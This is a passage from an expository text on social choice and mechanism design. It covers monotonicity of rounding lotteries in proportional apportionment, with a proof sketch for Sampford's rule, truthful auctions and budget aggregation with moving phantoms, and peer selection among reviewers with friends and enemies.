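Only the last two respond in the right direction.

### Selection monotonicity

Correa and colleagues propose that a rounding lottery should be *selection monotone*, a condition that rules out this paradox. The condition applies to every set T with as many parties as there are residual seats. If the residues of the parties in T rise or stay the same, those of all other parties fall or stay the same, and the number of residual seats doesn't change, then the chance that exactly the parties in T round up must not fall.

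The condition has to restrict how residues outside T can change. Suppose four parties have residues of 0.5 and there are two residual seats. Under any rounding lottery, some pair, say parties 1 and 2, rounds up together at least a sixth of the time. Now let party 3's residue rise to 0.99 and party 4's fall to 0.01. Party 3 must take one of the two seats 99 percent of the time, so parties 1 and 2 can win together at most 1 percent of the time, although their own residues haven't changed.

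Aziz states in a survey that AllocationFromShares violates selection monotonicity, but gives no example. The six parties are one example, and the earlier case with four groups is another. There, moving 0.02 of a seat from group 4 to group 1 cut the chance of groups 1 and 2 rounding up together from 49 to 1 percent. Correa and colleagues prove that under a selection monotone lottery, the chance of any particular set changes by at most the sum of the changes in the residues, which is 0.04 in the four-group example.

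Pipage rounding has no such jumps, but it fails too. Suppose six parties have residues of 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, in that order. Parties 1, 3 and 6 win the three residual seats about 2.7 percent of the time. If party 2's residue falls to 1/3 and party 6's rises to 2/3, their chance falls to zero. The winner of the first contest now has 2/3, and adding party 3's 1/3 makes exactly one, so parties 1 and 3 can't both win. Correa and colleagues also found a counterexample with the parties in random order, but the chance falls only from about 0.43 to 0.42 percent.

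Conditional Poisson sampling seemed more promising because it doesn't depend on the order of the parties and adds no pattern of its own. For six parties and three residual seats, Correa and colleagues wrote the condition as a polynomial with 705 terms, only one of them negative, and found residues for which that term outweighs all the others combined. In one of their counterexamples, party 1's residue rises by 10⁻¹⁶ at party 6's expense, and the chance of selecting the set containing parties 1, 2 and 3 falls by about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. They needed exact arithmetic to detect this violation because ordinary computer arithmetic isn't precise enough. No election will ever be decided by an effect this small, but the known counterexamples don't prove that every violation is so small.

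The main theorem of the 2024 paper is that Sampford's rule satisfies the condition exactly. Under this rule, a set's chance is its weight divided by the total weight of all sets of the same size. When the residues in T rise and the others fall, T's weight grows, but the total, a sum over a huge number of sets, may grow too. Correa and colleagues found a simple expression for this total. If one tosses a separate coin for each party, with the party's residue as the chance of heads, then the suitably scaled total is half the average distance between the number of heads and the number of residual seats. They use this expression to show that the total never grows fast enough to cancel T's gain.

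### Counting seats instead of rounded shares

Selection monotonicity assumes that every party's rounded-down share stays the same. When a share crosses a whole number, the chance of rounding up stops being a useful measure. Aziz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a four-seat house in which parties A and B are allies and C is their opponent.

| | A | B | C | Chance that A and B both round up | Chance that the allies get two seats |
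|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 80% | 80% |
| Share after | 1.03 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 0 | 95% |

Both allies have gained, and C has lost. The chance that A and B both round up falls to zero because only one residual seat remains. This doesn't hurt the alliance, because A's seat has gone from likely to guaranteed. The allies get two seats unless C wins the residual seat, which happens 5 percent of the time.

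Correa and colleagues therefore define a second condition in terms of seats. Suppose no share in a coalition falls and no share outside it rises. A lottery is *threshold monotone* if, for every number m, the coalition's chance of getting at least m seats doesn't fall. In other words, the coalition's new seat total must stochastically dominate its old one. The condition covers simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and blocking minorities. It also means that anyone who prefers the coalition to have more seats is at least as well off as before, however much they value each seat.

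Threshold monotonicity implies selection monotonicity. If no seats are guaranteed and a set has as many parties as there are seats, the set can fill every seat only if exactly those parties round up.

Grimmett's method passes this test for coalitions of two parties. We can see why by laying out the full shares instead of the residues, so that each party gets one seat for every mark in its interval. If two parties grow and all the others shrink, we can slide the new line so that both parties' new intervals cover their old ones. Sliding the line doesn't affect the odds because the position of the marks is random. With three or more growing parties, there may be no position that works for all of them, as in the case of the island's right-wing parties.

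The condition refers to vote shares rather than vote counts because no rounding lottery can satisfy the same condition for vote counts when there are at least four parties. Correa and colleagues prove this and give an example with eight seats.

| Party | Votes before | Share before | Votes after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 3.80 | 376 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 140 | 1.40 | 142 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 140 | 1.40 | 142 | 1.49 |
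| 4 | 140 | 1.40 | 100 | 1.05 |

Before the change, party 1 fails to win a residual seat 20 percent of the time. When that happens, two of the three small parties win both residual seats, so some pair, say parties 2 and 3, does so at least 6.7 percent of the time. After the change, parties 2 and 3 have more votes and the other two parties have fewer, but party 1's share has risen because the total number of votes has dropped by 5 percent. Party 1 now fails to win a residual seat only about 4 percent of the time, so parties 2 and 3 are less likely than before to win both. The population paradox in Virginia and Maine arose in a similar way.

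### Why Sampford's rule passes the test

After an extensive computer search for counterexamples, Correa and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that Sampford's rule is threshold monotone. The journal version of their paper, published in July 2026, still lists this as a conjecture. Aziz and colleagues proved it later that year, with extensive use of ChatGPT 5.6-Sol.

The earlier theorem doesn't settle the question because a coalition can reach a threshold in many ways. If the island's left needs only one residual seat, it may win that seat while the right wins two. When the left grows and the right shrinks, some of these outcomes become less likely. The proof has to show that other outcomes in which the left reaches the threshold gain at least as much probability as these lose.

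**The path.** Instead of comparing the two elections directly, the proof moves from the old shares q to the new shares q′ in a straight line:

q(λ) = (1 − λ) × q + λ × q′, with λ going from 0 to 1.

Along the path from the old shares to the new ones, no share in the coalition falls and no other share rises. The path is then cut wherever a share reaches a whole number. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, the first two of four parties form a coalition. The parties have shares of 1.4, 2.7, 1.2 and 0.7 in a house of six, which change to 2.2, 2.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Party 3's share falls to 1 a third of the way along, and party 1's reaches 2 after three quarters, so there are three pieces to examine. Over the whole path, the coalition's chance of getting at least five seats rises from 18 to 95 percent.

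Within a piece, the guaranteed seats and the number of residual seats, α, stay the same. If α is one, the coalition's chance of winning that seat is the sum of its members' residues, which can't fall as the coalition gains support. For larger α, it is enough to show that raising one member's residue doesn't lower the coalition's chance of winning at least m residual seats. The matching statement for outsiders follows because outsiders win every residual seat that the coalition doesn't.

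**The derivative.** Let i be the coalition member whose residue r_i rises. Set i aside and draw α − 1 of the other parties, with each possible set's probability proportional to the product of its members' odds. Call the result H. The proof uses three quantities:

- c(H) is the correction factor from Sampford's rule, the sum of 1 − r over the parties in H, and C is its average.
- J is 1 if H contains at least m − 1 coalition members and 0 otherwise.
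- B is the average total residue of the outsiders left out of H, counting only the cases in which H contains exactly m − 1 coalition members.

The rate at which the coalition's chance changes as r_i rises is then

[(C + (1 − r_i)²) × B + r_i × Cov(c(H), J)] / (C + 1 − r_i)².

B covers the cases in which party i is decisive because the coalition is one seat short and the last seat will go either to i or to an outsider. Only the covariance can be negative. If the coalition's other members have large residues, the draws that bring it close to the threshold tend to have small correction factors.

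For example, suppose four parties have residues of 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first two try to win both residual seats. If party 1's residue rises, the first term in the numerator is 0.220 and the second is −0.024, so the coalition's chance of winning both seats rises at a rate of about 0.46.

We can bound the negative term by splitting the covariance into one contribution from each party that could be in H. A coalition member's contribution is never negative, since its presence in H makes the coalition more likely to reach m − 1 members. An outsider's contribution can be negative because it takes a place that a coalition member could have filled. But losing one place reduces the coalition's number of members in H by at most one, in the sense of stochastic dominance. Aziz and colleagues derive this from Newton's inequalities, a classical result about sums of products. The lost place therefore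 matters only when the coalition would otherwise have had exactly m − 1 members in H, which is also the case that B counts.

With one more inequality for the sizes of the contributions, an outsider x contributes at worst

−C × r_x × P(H contains exactly m − 1 coalition members and not x).

Adding this up over all outsiders gives −C × B, so the covariance can't be lower than that. The numerator is therefore at least

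(C + (1 − r_i)²) × B − r_i × C × B = (1 − r_i) × (C + 1 − r_i) × B,

which is never negative.

When a share rises past a whole number, the formula changes because a residual seat has become a guaranteed one. But the odds of each complete allocation approach the same values from both sides, so the coalition's chance can't jump at the crossing. Since its chance also doesn't fall between crossings, it doesn't fall anywhere along the path.

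### Comparing two coalitions

Threshold monotonicity does not apply when some parties outside the coalition also gain support. A stronger condition compares one coalition whose members all gain support with another whose members all lose it, and allows any change in support for the remaining parties. A lottery is *pairwise threshold monotone* if at least one of the two coalitions' seat totals moves in the right direction at every threshold.

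Sampford's rule also satisfies a pairwise version of selection monotonicity. The gaining set's weight rises and the losing set's weight falls, and each set's chance is its weight divided by the same total. If the total rises, the losing set's chance must fall. Otherwise, the gaining set's chance must rise.

This argument doesn't carry over to thresholds. Correa and colleagues showed that no rounding lottery with full support is pairwise threshold monotone, using an example with twelve parties. Aziz and colleagues removed the assumption of full support and proved that no rounding lottery satisfies the condition with seven or more parties, even if the two coalitions share no members.

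The proof for seven parties uses two seats. Party 1 has a share of 0.6, and each of the six small parties has a share of 7/30, or about 0.233. In a graph of the lottery, each party is a point, and a line joins two parties if the lottery can give them the two seats. Each line's weight is the probability of that result. The weights of the lines at each point add up to that party's share, and the weights of the lines among the small parties add up to 0.4, the probability that party 1 gets no seat.

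Suppose two of these lines share no endpoint, and call the pairs they connect A and B. Now let party 1's share rise to almost one, while the members of A gain a tiny amount and the members of B lose a tiny amount. The other two small parties lose most of their support.

- Pair A can now win both seats only in the rare cases when party 1 misses out. Its chance of two seats falls, although both its members have gained.
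- Pair B also becomes less likely to win both seats, but its average number of seats has hardly changed. It must therefore win one seat more often, so its chance of at least one seat rises, although both its members have lost.

Neither coalition has moved in the right direction at every threshold. To avoid this, every two lines among the small parties must share an endpoint. That leaves only two possible shapes:

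- In a star, all the lines meet at one party. That party would win a seat at least 40 percent of the time, but its share is only 0.233.
- In a triangle, the lines connect only three parties. Whenever party 1 misses out, two of the three win, so together they need shares of at least 0.8. They have 0.7.

The lottery can't match the shares in either case. With six parties, the corresponding small shares would be 0.28 each, and three of them would total 0.84, which would no longer rule out the triangle.

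Aziz and colleagues describe the result as a counterpart of the Balinski–Young theorem for lotteries and coalitions. It seems less damaging than the original theorem, because the violation requires large changes among parties outside both coalitions, and a voter who switches parties doesn't cause such changes.

### Coalitions or growing houses

Sampford's rule can take a seat away when the house grows, because its full support includes the toxic allocations described in the previous section. Correa and colleagues point out that every lottery with full support has this problem, as does pipage rounding.

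Cumulative rounding avoids such allocations, but neither paper shows how it affects coalitions. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether any rounding lottery can be both threshold monotone and house monotone in every draw. For now, a parliament with a fixed number of seats has good reason to prefer Sampford's rule, while a funder that may find money for another grant has good reason to prefer cumulative rounding.

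### What becomes possible without quota

The difficulties with coalitions disappear if a method may violate quota. The method by Gölz and colleagues that gives the seats to the first h random arrivals shows this. (Each state's arrivals form a Poisson process, with a rate equal to its population.)

The proof that this method is population monotone in every draw resembles the one for divisor methods. The cutoff is the time of the last arrival that wins a seat. If the cutoff moves later or stays the same when the populations change, a growing state can't lose a seat, since its arrivals have moved earlier. If the cutoff moves earlier, a shrinking state can't gain a seat, since its arrivals have moved later. The random arrival times serve as the rounding points, except that each state has its own, so a small state can win the first seat ahead of a large one, as exact expected shares require.

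Because the result of any one election is the same as drawing each seat separately, a coalition's seat total depends only on its combined fraction of the votes, and a larger fraction improves its chance of reaching every threshold. The method is therefore threshold monotone. It even satisfies the pairwise condition for raw votes: if one coalition gains votes and another loses votes, the first can lose ground as a fraction of the total only if the total has grown, and then the second loses ground too. (This follows from the distribution of the seats, though Gölz and colleagues don't discuss coalitions.)

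The drawback is that results can be far from proportional. On the island, the left's chance of a majority would fall from 16 to 8 percent when it loses the 60 votes, as it should, but a coalition with 35 percent of the votes would win a majority about one time in six. Under Sampford's rule, this happens about once in a thousand elections. Gölz and colleagues ask whether a population monotone method with exact expected shares could at least satisfy one half of quota, meaning either that no state gets less than its share rounded down or that none gets more than its share rounded up.

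### What a voter can gain

A voter may approve of some parties and want them to win as many seats as possible in total. If the voter switches from an approved party to a disapproved one, one approved share falls, one disapproved share rises and the rest stay the same. Under a threshold monotone lottery, the approved parties become no more likely to reach any given number of seats. As Correa and colleagues note, the voter therefore can't gain by supporting an opponent, whether they care about a majority, dislike risk or enjoy it. The same holds for a group of voters who approve of the same parties. On the island, the 60 left-wing voters would have no reason to defect under Sampford's rule, since doing so would cut the left's chance of a majority from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 84,000.

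The guarantee doesn't cover the choice between two approved parties. Suppose four parties have shares of 0.5 each, there are two seats, and a group of voters supports parties 1 and 2. Under Sampford's rule, these two parties get no seats with probability 1/6, one with probability 2/3 and both with probability 1/6. If all their supporters vote for party 1, it has a share of exactly one and always gets one seat. Combining votes is therefore better for supporters who want to be sure of some representation, but splitting them is better for those who need both seats.

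Threshold monotonicity also doesn't cover the decision whether to vote at all, because it guarantees nothing when some approved parties' shares rise and others fall. An extra vote for one approved party raises that party's share but slightly lowers the shares of all the others, including the other approved parties.

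## When participants care about more than their own selection

A rounding lottery keeps reviewers honest if they care only about their own place, because their group's share determines their odds of getting one. But members of a committee may also care how many places each field gets, how close a budget comes to the one they wanted, or whether a friend wins. The lottery keeps people honest under only some of these preferences.

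Linear preferences are the easiest to protect. Someone has linear preferences if each extra seat for a group is worth as much to them as the last. If a seat for group j is worth w_j, their utility from the seats t_1, …, t_ℓ is

Σ w_j × t_j, summed over the groups j.

Under a lottery with exact expected shares, t_j is s_j on average, so the expected utility is Σ w_j × s_j, the same utility the person would get if groups could receive fractions of a seat. So if nobody can gain by misreporting in the fractional mechanism, nobody can gain on average after the lottery. This holds whether or not the lottery satisfies quota.

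If the fractional mechanism already rewards lying, though, the lottery leaves that incentive unchanged. In ExactDollarPartition, a reviewer in group 1 who wants group 2 to win as many grants as possible does best by giving group 2 their entire point, whatever its members deserve, because this maximizes group 2's share.

*Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) applies the linear principle to dividing items among people. Its mechanism calculates each person's fractional share of each item, then draws an owner for each item separately, using the shares as probabilities. Separate draws are enough because nobody has to receive a particular number of items. If there are many more items than people, the result is very likely to be envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's items.

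### Auctions, where the fractions may not fit

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items. The classic Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule makes honest bidding optimal by picking the most valuable allocation and charging each bidder the value the others lose because of that bidder's presence. But finding the most valuable allocation is NP-hard, and using an approximately best one instead can give bidders a reason to misreport.

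Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, avoid this problem with fractions and a lottery.

1. Allow bidders to receive fractions of bundles. Find the best fractional allocation, which is much easier, and calculate the VCG prices for it.
2. Divide all the fractions and prices by a fixed number α.
3. Write the reduced allocation as a weighted average of whole allocations, and draw one of them with the weights as probabilities.
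4. Charge prices that equal the reduced prices on average.

The bidders' values for bundles can be nonlinear, because the calculation has a separate fraction for every bundle. For example, two items may be worth far more together than separately. Only the value of a *chance* of getting a bundle has to be proportional to that chance.

A small example shows why step 2 is necessary. Three bidders each want two of the items a, b and c.

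| Bidder | Bundle | Value | Best fraction | Price of the fraction | Chance of winning | Price if they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 120 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 2 | b and c | 80 | 1/2 | 30 | 1/3 | 60 |
| 3 | a and c | 60 | 1/2 | 20 | 1/3 | 40 |

Any two of these bundles overlap, so only one bidder can win. The best whole allocation is worth 120, but giving everybody half a bundle is worth 130. No lottery can give each bidder a chance of 1/2, because it would need 1.5 winners per draw on average. Dividing by 1.5 lowers each chance to 1/3, which a lottery can provide. (Bidder 1's price of 10 is the difference between the 80 that the others could get without bidder 1 and the 70 that they get now.)

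For these bundles, the best fractional allocation is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the best whole-number allocation, whatever the bids. This worst-case ratio is called the *integrality gap*, and α must be at least as large.

The auctioneer has to divide by α even when the best fractional allocation is already whole. If bidder 1 bids 150, the best allocation gives that bidder the whole bundle at a price of 80. Without the division, this lie would earn a certain profit of 120 − 80 = 40, while an honest bid earns (120 − 20)/3 = 33.3 on average. With the division, the lie wins only two thirds of the time and earns 26.7 on average. The division preserves the incentive to bid honestly, but it sometimes leaves the items unsold when there is an obvious buyer.

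Apportionment needs no such reduction, because AllocationFromShares can turn any list of shares into a lottery over whole allocations.

The lottery has to match the reduced fractions exactly. If it gives some bidders too high a chance of winning a bundle, the auctioneer can withdraw that bundle in some draws, since removing a bundle never makes an allocation invalid. In *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation*, Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler (2014) find a lottery very close to these fractions, then reduce the fractions slightly more and correct the lottery to match.

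The loss in value depends on the auction. With m different items, the fraction of the best possible value that Lavi and Swamy guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With enough copies of each item, the loss can be made arbitrarily small.

### Dividing a whole-number budget

Linear preferences are a poor description of someone who wants three hours of talks at a workshop, since a fourth hour would make things worse. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, study voters who each have an ideal division of a budget and want the result to be as close to it as possible. The budget consists of b indivisible units, such as hours in a programme or posts at a university. If a voter's ideal is p and the result is a, the voter's distance from the result is

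Σ |p_j − a_j|, summed over the alternatives j.

Every misplaced unit adds two to the distance, one where it is missing and one where it is unwanted, so minimising the distance maximises the number of units spent as the voter wished.

Averaging the ballots gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people divide ten hours between talks and posters. One wants 6 hours of talks and 4 of posters, and the other wants 2 and 8, so the average is 4 and 6. If the first person asks for 10 and 0 instead, the average becomes 6 and 4, which is what they wanted.

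Medians are harder to manipulate, but the medians for the different alternatives may not add up to the budget. *Moving-phantom mechanisms*, which Rupert Freeman and co-authors introduced in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), solve this by adding artificial votes called phantoms. Each alternative receives the median of its n real votes and n + 1 phantoms. The phantoms start at zero and rise on a fixed schedule, the same for every alternative, until the medians add up to the budget.

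Lying doesn't help a voter. Suppose one voter changes their honest ballot while the phantoms stay still. A median moves only if the voter's number crosses it, and then it moves away from what the voter really wants. If these movements add up to y units, the phantoms then have to rise or fall until the total is b again, which moves the medians by at most y units in total. Even if all of that movement favours the voter, it only offsets the earlier loss. Papers on budgets and auctions call a mechanism *truthful* if lying doesn't help.

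The schedule determines how the budget is divided:

- The **independent markets** mechanism keeps the phantoms equally spaced, at 0, c, 2c and so on up to nc, while c rises. (They stop at b.) If every voter wants to spend the whole budget on a single alternative, the result is the exact average of the ballots.
- The **utilitarian** mechanism moves one phantom at a time from 0 to b. It minimises the sum of all the voters' distances. If every voter wants to spend everything on a single alternative, the most popular one gets the whole budget.

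*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) presents truthful mechanisms outside this family, but these two are enough to show what rounding does.

### Eight posts and six departments

Both mechanisms can produce fractions even when every ballot uses whole numbers, and rounding those fractions can make lying worthwhile. In an example by Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors, ten voters divide eight units among six alternatives, as a committee might divide eight posts among physics and five small departments. Five members want all the posts in physics. The other five each want seven in physics and one in a small department, with each choosing a different department.

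Under independent markets, the median for physics is the highest phantom, 10c, because all ten votes are above it. For each of the five small departments, nine votes and one phantom are at zero, so the median is the next phantom, c. The total is 10c + 5c = 15c, which equals eight when c is 8/15.

Hamilton's method then rounds up the shares of three of the small departments, and a tie-break decides which. Suppose department 6's share is not rounded up, and the member who wanted a post there asks for eight posts in physics instead.

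| | Physics | Departments 2 to 6 | Distance from this member's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Shares, honest ballot | 5.33 | 0.53 each | 4.27 |
| After Hamilton's method | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Shares, false ballot | 5.71 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0 | 4.57 |
| After Hamilton's method | 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The false ballot makes the fractional result worse for this member, as it should in a truthful mechanism. But it also raises physics' residue from 0.33 to 0.71, above the small departments' residues, so physics now gets one of the residual posts. After rounding, the lie results in one more post where the member wanted it.

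Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors prove that independent markets also stop being truthful under the quota method. They prove the same for *stationary* divisor methods with Δ above zero, where Δ is the fraction between any two whole numbers at which the method rounds up. For some of these methods, including Webster's (Δ = 1/2) and Jefferson's (Δ = 1), the proof assumes that ties go to the alternative with the larger share. The proof doesn't cover Adams's method, where Δ is zero, or Huntington–Hill, which doesn't round up at a constant fraction.

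The utilitarian mechanism followed by Hamilton's method remains truthful. When the mechanism stops, at most one of its phantoms is between whole numbers. If all the ballots are whole, every fractional median must lie on that phantom, so all the fractional shares are equal. Their residues are then equal too, and a fixed order of the alternatives decides which ones Hamilton's method rounds up. However, the utilitarian mechanism can ignore minorities. In the example, it gives all eight posts to physics, although half the committee wanted a post somewhere else.

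### Moving the phantoms in whole steps

One can round the movement of the phantoms instead of the result. In an *integral moving-phantom mechanism*, each alternative has its own n + 1 phantoms, whose positions are always whole numbers. At each step of a fixed schedule, at most one phantom across all alternatives moves up by one.

If the ballots are whole as well, the medians are always whole numbers. Their sum rises by at most one per step, so it can't skip b. The earlier argument for truthfulness doesn't depend on fractions, so it still applies, and every mechanism of this kind is truthful.

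Truthfulness alone doesn't make the schedule sensible. Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors illustrate the method with two voters whose ideals are (4, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). Their example schedule leads to (2, 1, 1), which spends a unit on the third option even though neither voter wants it.

Adapting the independent markets mechanism gives a better schedule. The phantoms follow their usual path, but the adapted mechanism rounds each position down and sets an upper limit for each phantom. When several phantoms would move at once, they move one at a time in a fixed order. If every voter wants only one alternative, each alternative receives its average rounded up or down. Rounding the phantoms up instead would break this guarantee. For example, suppose there are four units and six voters, three of whom want the first alternative while the other three each want a different one of the remaining alternatives.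 Rounding up would give every alternative one unit, although the first alternative's average is two.

In the example with eight posts, the rounded-down schedule gives seven posts to physics and one to department 2. (This calculation is not in the paper.) While c is below one, it rounds down to zero, so the small departments get nothing as physics' allocation rises to seven. The eighth post goes to the first small department in the order. This result is far from the fractional shares of 5.33 for physics and 0.53 for department 2, so a mechanism with built-in rounding may violate quota relative to the mechanism it came from.

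### Representation gives people a reason to hide what they share

A guarantee for voters who want only one alternative is weak, because most voters want a mixture. Suppose two voters divide two units among four alternatives, and their ideals are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). An integral moving-phantom mechanism may choose (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives the second voter nothing, because it treats each alternative separately and doesn't account for the same voter losing on both.

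A modest remedy is to require *justified representation*. With n voters and b units, any n/b voters have a claim to one unit. If at least that many voters all want units to go to the same alternative, at least one of them must get at least one unit spent as they wished. Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors prove that no deterministic mechanism for whole-number ballots can guarantee this while being truthful and treating all voters alike. A computer found the contradiction with three voters, four alternatives and three units. The human-readable proof goes through 45 sets of ballots and uses truthfulness 203 times.

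A stronger version of justified representation has a much shorter proof, which also shows where the conflict comes from. Under this version, if ℓ × n/b voters all want more of the same alternative than it gets, then at least one of them must have ℓ units spent as they wished. The proof also assumes that no alternative gets less than the lowest vote for it or more than the highest. Take three voters and three units again:

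- voter 1 wants (1, 2, 0, 0);
- voter 2 wants (1, 0, 2, 0);
- voter 3 wants (1, 0, 0, 2).

Everyone wants exactly one unit for the first alternative, so it gets one. The other two units can't cover all three remaining alternatives. If the second gets nothing, voter 1 has only one unit where they wanted it.

Now voter 1 claims to want (0, 3, 0, 0). As a third of the electorate, voter 1 is entitled to one unit, which can only go to the second alternative. The first alternative must still get its unit. Otherwise, voters 2 and 3 would have to share the other two units. If they got one each, they would fall short of the two units they can claim together for the alternative they both want. If one of them got both, the other would have nothing. So voter 1 now has two units where it actually wants them. It gains by pretending not to care about the shared alternative, because the unit for that alternative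 then comes out of the other voters' share.

### Fractional ballots lead to a dictator

Everything so far assumed whole-number ballots. If voters may submit fractions while the result must still be whole, the possibilities almost disappear. Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors prove that a deterministic truthful mechanism must then have a dictator, a voter who always gets one of the whole divisions closest to their ideal. The result has two conditions:

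- Every whole division must be possible under some set of ballots.
- With m alternatives, (m − 1) × b must be at least two.

The second condition excludes only the choice between two alternatives for a single unit, where a majority vote works.

Fractions matter because they let voters express more rankings. A voter whose ideal is (2, 1, 0) likes that division best and is indifferent between (1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0), which are all at a distance of 2 from it. A voter whose ideal is (1.6, 1.4, 0) also likes (2, 1, 0) best, but has a clear second choice, (1, 2, 0). If the ideal is (1.4, 1.6, 0), the first and second choices swap. The proof shows that such swaps connect all the whole divisions closely enough for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to apply. This theorem says that with at least three possible results, only a dictatorship can make honest voting always optimal.

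The mechanism could first round each ballot to the nearest whole division and then use integral phantoms. Lying could then reduce a participant's distance by at most m. With eight posts and six departments, a limit of six is too loose to be useful, since the greatest possible distance is only 16. With a budget of 8,000 units, the greatest distance is 16,000, so a gain of six hardly matters.

### A lottery for whole-number ballots

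A rounding lottery avoids most of these difficulties if the ballots are whole. The following derivation is not in the paper by Schmidt-Kraepelin and co-authors.

Suppose an alternative has a share s between the whole numbers a and a + 1, and a voter wants it to get p units.

1. Since p is whole, it can't lie strictly between a and a + 1. The distance |p − t| therefore changes at a constant rate as t goes from a to a + 1.
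2. A rounding lottery gives the alternative a + 1 units with probability s − a and a units otherwise, so the average is s.
3. The average distance is therefore |p − s|, the same as the distance from the share.
4. Adding up the alternatives gives the voter's total expected distance, which equals their distance from the fractional result.

If the fractional mechanism is truthful, it therefore stays truthful in expectation after any rounding lottery. For example, when the member who wanted seven posts in physics votes honestly, physics gets five posts two thirds of the time and six otherwise. The average shortfall is 1.67 posts, the same as with the fractional share of 5.33. The member's total expected distance is 4.27 with the honest ballot and 4.57 with the false one, so lying no longer helps. The independent markets mechanism also keeps its proportional averages, which the utilitarian mechanism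 doesn't offer.

The first step fails if ballots can be fractional. Suppose one unit is to be divided between two alternatives, and a voter's ideal division and the fractional shares are both (0.5, 0.5). The shares are at distance 0 from the voter's ideal, but either whole-number result is at distance 1 from it.

This can make exaggeration worthwhile. If the only voter has an ideal of (0.6, 0.4) and reports it truthfully, a moving-phantom mechanism returns that ballot, and the expected distance from the ideal after the lottery is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96. If the voter asks for (1, 0) instead, the distance is certain to be 0.8. An organisation that uses such a lottery should therefore accept only whole-number ballots.

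The derivation extends to any preference that is a sum of terms, each depending on only one group's seats. Under the lottery, the expected value of each term follows a straight line between neighbouring whole numbers, so the fractional mechanism must be truthful for these straight-line preferences. A person's preference for being selected has this form, since the runner-up in a group, for example, wins exactly when the group gets at least two seats. The derivation does not cover a preference for a coalition winning a majority, because that depends on which parties round up together.

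### Reviewers with friends and enemies

Strategyproofness in peer selection does not stop someone from misreporting to help a friend win, and newer work often has the same limit. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) deals with restrictions on who may win together, but it still protects only against participants' attempts to change their own chances of winning.

Olckers and Walsh conclude from field studies that nepotism is common. In the promotion study, employees who lowered their competitors' grades also tended to inflate the grades of coworkers they weren't competing with. A mechanism that removes only the motive to harm competitors would not prevent this inflation.

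In ExactDollarPartition, putting known friends in the same group stops them from helping each other, and the same method stops known enemies from hurting each other. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) applies a similar idea to conferences, where conflicts of interest can come from supervision or a shared institution as well as from authorship. The approach works only if relationships fall into separate clusters. If A knows B, B knows C, and so on through the whole field, everyone would have to be in one group, and nobody would be left to review them.

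In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) study what is possible without this separation. In their model, one person will receive a grant, and everybody except the organiser knows who is needy. Any two people are friends, enemies or impartial towards each other. People care first about their own chance of getting the grant. If that stays the same, they want higher chances for their friends and lower ones for their enemies, regardless of who is needy. A good mechanism must make honesty optimal whatever the others report, and must always choose a needy person if there is one.

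If the organiser knows who is impartial towards whom, and any two people have a third person who is impartial towards both, a mechanism can give all the needy people the same chance of selection when everyone is honest. It determines each person's chance using only reports from people impartial towards them, so nobody can affect their own chance or that of a friend or enemy.

Enemies can sometimes do the judging. The mechanism picks one person in advance to receive any probability that it doesn't assign to the others, and uses only the reports of that person's enemies. Each judge can influence only the chances of their own enemies. If a judge calls one enemy undeserving, the lost probability goes to the judge's other enemies, so the judge gains nothing. This assumes that people dislike all their enemies equally. For the mechanism to identify the needy, any two of the other candidates must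 have a common enemy among the judges. A similar mechanism works with friends if people like all their friends equally.

If the organiser doesn't know the relationships, no mechanism can meet both requirements with four or more people. The case of four people shows why. Compare two situations:

- In the first, only person 1 is needy, and persons 1 and 2 are enemies.
- In the second, only person 4 is needy, and persons 3 and 4 are enemies.

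All other pairs are impartial. Under the honest reports from the first situation, person 1 wins for certain. Person 1 then switches to the report that would be honest in the second situation, which can't change person 1's own chance. Next, person 2 switches to their own honest report for the second situation. If person 2's switch lowered person 1's chance, person 2 would have had a reason to lie in the first situation, so person 1 still wins for certain.

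In the second situation, person 4 wins. If persons 4 and 3 switch to their reports from the first situation, person 4 still wins for certain, by the same reasoning. But both sets of changes lead to the same four reports, and only one person can win.

Knowing the relationships isn't always enough either. Suppose everyone belongs to one of two hostile camps. If someone's report could shift some of the chance of winning between the camps, they would want to shift it toward their own, whoever was needy. So no report can affect either camp's chance of winning, and the prize can't be directed to whichever camp has someone in need. Bloch and co-authors prove this for networks in which friends of friends are friends, enemies of enemies are friends and friends of enemies are enemies. With at least four people, a good mechanism exists for such a network only if everyone is friends or there are at least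 three clusters with no friendships or enmities between them.

Without knowledge of the relationships, an organiser can still do better than drawing a name from a hat. Bloch and co-authors compare two honest but imperfect lotteries:

- **A random selector.** The mechanism draws one person, who chooses somebody else. The selector will choose a friend if they have one, and has no reason to pass over a needy friend for another. If each person is needy with probability q, a selector with f friends picks a needy person with probability 1 − (1 − q)^f.
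- **A vote on a random pair.** The mechanism draws two people, and everybody else votes between them. The chance of a needy winner is at most 1 − (1 − q)².

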